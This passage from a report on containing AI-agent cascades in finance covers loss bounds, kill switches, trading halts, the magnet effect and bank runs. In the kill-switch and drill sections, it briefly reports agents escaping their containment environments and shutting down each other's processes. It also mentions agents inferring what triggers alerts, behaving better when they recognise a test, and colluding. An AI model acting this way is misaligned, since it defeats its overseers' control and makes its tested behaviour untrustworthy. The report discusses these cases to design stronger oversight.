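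The *exposure rate* is the most money the agents can put at risk per minute. The last term covers assets that the agents held when the trouble began and cannot sell afterwards. Suppose a firm's agents can trade at most £2 million a minute, the firm needs three minutes to notice a fault and two more to stop the agents, and the agents already hold £15 million of company bonds that nobody will buy in a panic. The bound is 2 × (3 + 2) + 15 = £25 million. The actual loss should be much smaller, because the bound assumes that everything the agents bought or held becomes worthless. This assumption is too pessimistic for shares but realistic for payments to a fraudster. It is too optimistic for a firm that sells borrowed shares, as Knight did, because their price can rise without limit before the firm buys them back.

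In this example, halving the detection time saves £3 million, while halving the holding of hard-to-sell bonds saves £7.5 million. A firm that emphasises the speed of its kill switch may therefore be reducing the smaller part of the loss.

The multiplication is valid only if something outside the agents caps the exposure rate. Without a cap, a cascade can speed up while people are working out what is happening. If the agents trade £1 million in the first minute and double the amount every minute, they trade £31 million in five minutes and just over £1 billion in ten. With a cap of £2 million a minute, they trade £9 million in five minutes and £19 million in ten, so a slow response adds far less exposure.

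Knight's positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, and it lost about $10 million a minute. At that pace, it would have lost about $50 million if it had stopped after five minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. The time needed to stop a system also includes time spent on the wrong remedy, as when Knight's engineers removed the new software from seven servers on which it was working correctly, which set off the fault on those servers too.

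A drill can measure some of the terms better than others:

| Term | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | Send orders that should exceed the cap and check that the system blocks them | Routes around the cap, such as another market or account |
| Time to detect | Plant a fault without warning the staff and wait for someone to react | Faults of a kind that nobody thought to plant |
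| Time to stop | Order a stop and time the last order that gets out | Hesitation when a stop would cost real money |
| Positions that cannot be unwound | Estimate the buyers left in a severe scenario | Almost everything about a real panic |

A cascade is also likely to take longer to detect than a fault in one firm. Each firm sees its own agent selling into a falling market, which may be what the agent is supposed to do. Only an exchange or a supervisor, watching orders from many firms, can see that the agents are driving one another's selling. A drill for cascades would therefore have to involve several firms, with the staff at each unaware of what the others had been told.

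The bound also leaves out losses to people who were not trading. The bounds of ten such firms add up to £250 million, but if their selling cuts the value of a £2 trillion stock market by 5%, investors lose £100 billion on paper, at least for a while. A firm should state whose losses its containment claim covers.

### Halts and price bands

Exchanges have two main ways to stop everyone at once. A *market-wide halt* suspends trading in all shares when an index falls by a set amount. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. A *price band* applies to a single share or fund. Under the system US exchanges introduced after the flash crash, nobody may trade a large company's shares more than 5% above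 or below their average price over the last five minutes, and smaller companies have wider bands. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The five-second pause in futures trading during the flash crash is the best-known success. It is only one case, and no one can know how the price would have moved without the pause. The pause also did not stop the damage to individual shares, which traded on other exchanges. The market-wide halt in force at the time was not triggered, because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by a little over 9%.

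The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 as investors reacted to the pandemic, and each fall triggered a 15-minute halt in trading across US markets. On three of those days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and on 16 March it closed down 12%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The index never reached the next threshold, a 13% fall, which is consistent with that conclusion but also with the halts having made little difference. A pause can interrupt a feedback loop, but it doesn't remove a shared reason to sell, and the news about the pandemic was just as bad 15 minutes later.

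#### More than a thousand pauses in a day

On 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in China, US shares opened sharply lower. According to a research note by SEC staff, the price bands caused 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. A fund normally trades close to the value of its basket because arbitrageurs buy the fund when it is cheaper than the basket and sell the shares in it. With many of the shares paused or not yet open, arbitrageurs could not work out what a fund was worth or sell the shares to offset their purchase, so they stayed away. One large fund tracking the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, while another tracking the same index fell by about 8%.

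Each pause made sense for the share concerned, but together the pauses cut the links that kept prices consistent. A supervisor who had tested the bands on one share at a time would have had no reason to expect this problem. The episode supports Menkveld and Yueshen's concern about broken links between markets in 2010. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause.

#### China's four-day experiment

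China introduced a rule for halting its stock market at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5%. Within about ten minutes of reopening, the fall had reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the same thing happened much faster, and the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

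China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew they might have only minutes left to do so. The rule probably increased the selling it was meant to stop, but Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, and the rule was in force too briefly for anyone to tell how much of the selling it caused.

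### The rush to sell before a halt

Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how it can arise even when all investors are rational. In the paper's model, the more optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can sell quickly if prices fall and still repay the loan, but if it closes, they can't sell until it reopens, when the shares may be worth less than the debt. They therefore have to sell shares and repay their loans before the market closes. The buyers are more pessimistic and will pay only a lower price, so the price falls towards the threshold and a closure becomes even more likely.

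Suppose an index is down 4%, trading halts when it is down 5%, and an outside investor's sales lower it by another 0.4%. With a feedback gain of 0.5, the index falls a further 0.8% in total and the market stays open. If worried investors sell early and raise the gain to 0.7, the same sales lower the index by more than 1.3% and trigger the halt.

Chen and his co-authors found that the rule lowers share prices and makes them more volatile, particularly near the threshold. They also concluded that anyone planning such a rule will underestimate how often it will be triggered if they rely on records from before its introduction, because investors had no reason then to sell ahead of it. This is an example of the Lucas critique, since the safety device itself changes how investors behave.

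The evidence from real markets is mixed. An earlier version of the US rule halted trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. The first pause came after the Dow had fallen 350 points. When trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in under half an hour, which closed the market for the day. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied shares in Taiwan, which could not move more than 7% in a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit, where a cascade of selling would push them. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such acceleration in Spain, where a share that hits its limit goes into a short auction and then resumes trading. The difference fits the theory, since investors have less reason to rush if they can trade again in five minutes.

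AI agents might rush to sell before a trading halt even more than people do. An agent can read the halt rule, check every second how close the price is to the threshold, and sell within a fraction of a second. A learning agent could discover by trial and error that selling at a 4% fall pays better than waiting for 5%. The AFM's extreme scenario for markets ten years from now includes agents that infer which behaviour triggers alerts. A laboratory could test fairly cheaply whether a halt makes agents rush, by running the same agents in the same simulated market with and without one and comparing how fast they sell as prices approach the threshold. If selling speeds up only when the halt exists, the exchange should consider shorter pauses or thresholds that are further apart.

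### Where no one can pause everyone

Trading halts work on exchanges because trades there pass through one operator, or a few that coordinate. Deposits, payments and purchases have no such operator or coordinated group. If agents begin moving money out of a bank, the bank can slow its own outgoing payments, but it cannot control the agents or the other banks they are watching.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how little time even human depositors can leave the authorities to act. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day, together more than four-fifths of its deposits. The authorities had the night to prepare, and they closed the bank the next morning. This ended the run there, but the same day customers of another bank, Signature, withdrew about a fifth of its deposits within hours. Depositors elsewhere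 were now reacting partly to the closure itself. Signature closed two days later, and the government guaranteed all the deposits at both banks.

AI agents can make withdrawals through the night. Faster withdrawals raise the exposure rate in the loss formula, but detecting and stopping a cascade takes as long as before because both still involve officials making phone calls.

Governments have sometimes paused a whole banking system. In February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks, which spread the run as depositors in other states hurried to withdraw their money before their own banks closed. On 6 March President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States. Banks that the government judged sound began to reopen a week later, and Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, reports that Americans returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded within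 two weeks. He credits a new law that in effect promised full insurance for deposits in the reopened banks. The national pause ended the run largely because of what the government did during it.

A week without banks would do far more damage now, because most wages, rents and bills are paid electronically. Agents could also keep moving money through foreign accounts or cryptocurrency markets, which never close. Closing an exchange for 15 minutes mainly postpones trades, but even a short stop in payments does harm. If a bank blocks all payments by agents at four o'clock on payday, it may stop a run, but some customers will miss their rent, and a small firm may be unable to pay its suppliers. This harm also affects safety, because officials who know that a stop will hurt many people are likely to wait longer before ordering one.

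Slowing agents down is often less disruptive than stopping them. Amazon's engineers ended the overload of October 2025 partly by holding back new work. A bank could let each agent move a limited sum per hour and hold larger transfers until the customer confirmed them. To do this, the bank has to know which payments come from agents. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it acted for and what authority it had. Some firms have responded by restricting outside agents' access to customers' accounts. This keeps the exposure small for now, but an agent that logs in with its owner's password looks like the owner to the firm.

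Breeden, thinking mainly of cyberattacks, has asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do, and whether important firms need completely separate backup systems. Such arrangements would make a shutdown less disruptive, and so easier to order in time, but they would not stop a cascade themselves.

### Kill switches

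The Bank of England has moved towards the idea of an emergency stop for AI during 2026. Breeden raised the possibility in her June speech. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* noted that members of parliament had earlier accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach". By 30 September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, in the trade publication Central Banking).

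Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech at the University of Exeter, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), on two ways in which firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. He was interested in "deep trading agents", which would learn their own strategies and which their owners would only partly understand. According to Kitco's *Bank England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (2024), he thought such agents might collude, seek out instability because it was profitable, or be unprepared for turmoil. He wanted traders to test their models extensively against one another before using them, which is still more than the European rules require.

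In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). But in a November 2026 speech he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten *liquidity provision*, which means standing ready to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The threat to liquidity provision complicates the case for a kill switch, because a switch that stops all the agents also stops the ones that are buying.

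Suppose that people in a panic are selling £40 million more in shares each minute than they are buying, while AI agents are buying £30 million more than they are selling. The market is short of buyers by £10 million a minute. A kill switch that stopped only the AI agents would raise the shortage to £40 million a minute, whereas a halt for everybody would stop both sides. The same switch would work well if the agents were doing the selling, so whoever controls it has to find out quickly whether the agents are buying or selling.

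European rules require firms to mark orders that come from algorithms, so an exchange can tell automated trading from manual trading, but the mark doesn't show which company's language model an agent runs on. If a bad update to one model caused the trouble, the exchange could not identify the agents that used it unless firms had registered that information beforehand. The model's supplier could turn it off for everyone, but this would also cut off its customers in hospitals, shops and power companies.

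A sudden stop can also raise the last term of the loss formula. If the switch cuts off an arbitrage agent after it has bought futures but before it has sold the matching shares, the firm is left exposed to the whole market. If this happened at hundreds of firms, the stop could cost more than a slower one that let agents finish their trades. A sensible switch would therefore have settings between on and off, such as one that lets an agent reduce its positions but not add to them. Even that setting needs care, because agents all reducing their positions at once would create a fire sale.

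The agents should also be unable to interfere with the switch. OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026 from the environments meant to contain them, and some agents in Anthropic's experiment shut down one another's processes. An exchange, for example, can refuse an agent's orders without the agent's cooperation.

### What a drill can prove

A claim that a cascade would be stopped is easier to test than a claim that none will start, because an exchange can stage a test of its stopping mechanism whenever it likes. If a firm passes 59 unannounced drills in a row, it can say with 95% confidence that it would pass at least 95% of drills of the same kind, because a firm with a lower pass rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. At one drill a week, this takes a little over a year, whereas supporting a claim of less than one cascade a century takes 300 years without one. Showing a 99% pass rate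 takes 299 successful drills, which is still feasible if most are automated.

The drills also require less understanding of the agents. A test of whether an agent will start a cascade may produce a misleading result if the agent recognises the test and behaves unusually well. Recognising a drill doesn't change whether the exchange can block the agent's orders, provided the block works from outside the agent.

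A real crisis may not resemble the drills a firm has passed. All 59 might take place on quiet afternoons, when the network is fast, the right people are at their desks and stopping costs nothing. The firm can make the drills more realistic by holding some at night, flooding its systems with messages during others, and occasionally making the person in charge unavailable. It should also rehearse restarting. If every agent resumes at the same second with a backlog of orders, the restart can cause a new shock, much as Amazon's servers overloaded the system that was reconnecting them.

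A market-wide halt is harder to test. An exchange can feed its software false prices outside trading hours to check that it halts trading at a 7% fall, but it can't create a real panic to see whether investors would rush to sell before the halt. The mechanism is therefore well tested, but the evidence of its effect on behaviour comes from a handful of days, such as those in 1997, 2016 and 2020. Four of those days involved the current American rule, and none involved a market in which AI agents did much of the trading.

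A successful stop can still leave large losses. If a firm's losses are bounded at £25 million per stop and it needs to use its kill switch three times in a week, it may lose £75 million. A containment claim should therefore also include a limit on how often the firm may restart before the supervisor investigates. Slow damage may never trigger a halt. Agents that withdraw 1% of a bank's remaining deposits each working day stay below any alarm set for a sudden run, but after ten weeks they will have removed about 40% of the money.
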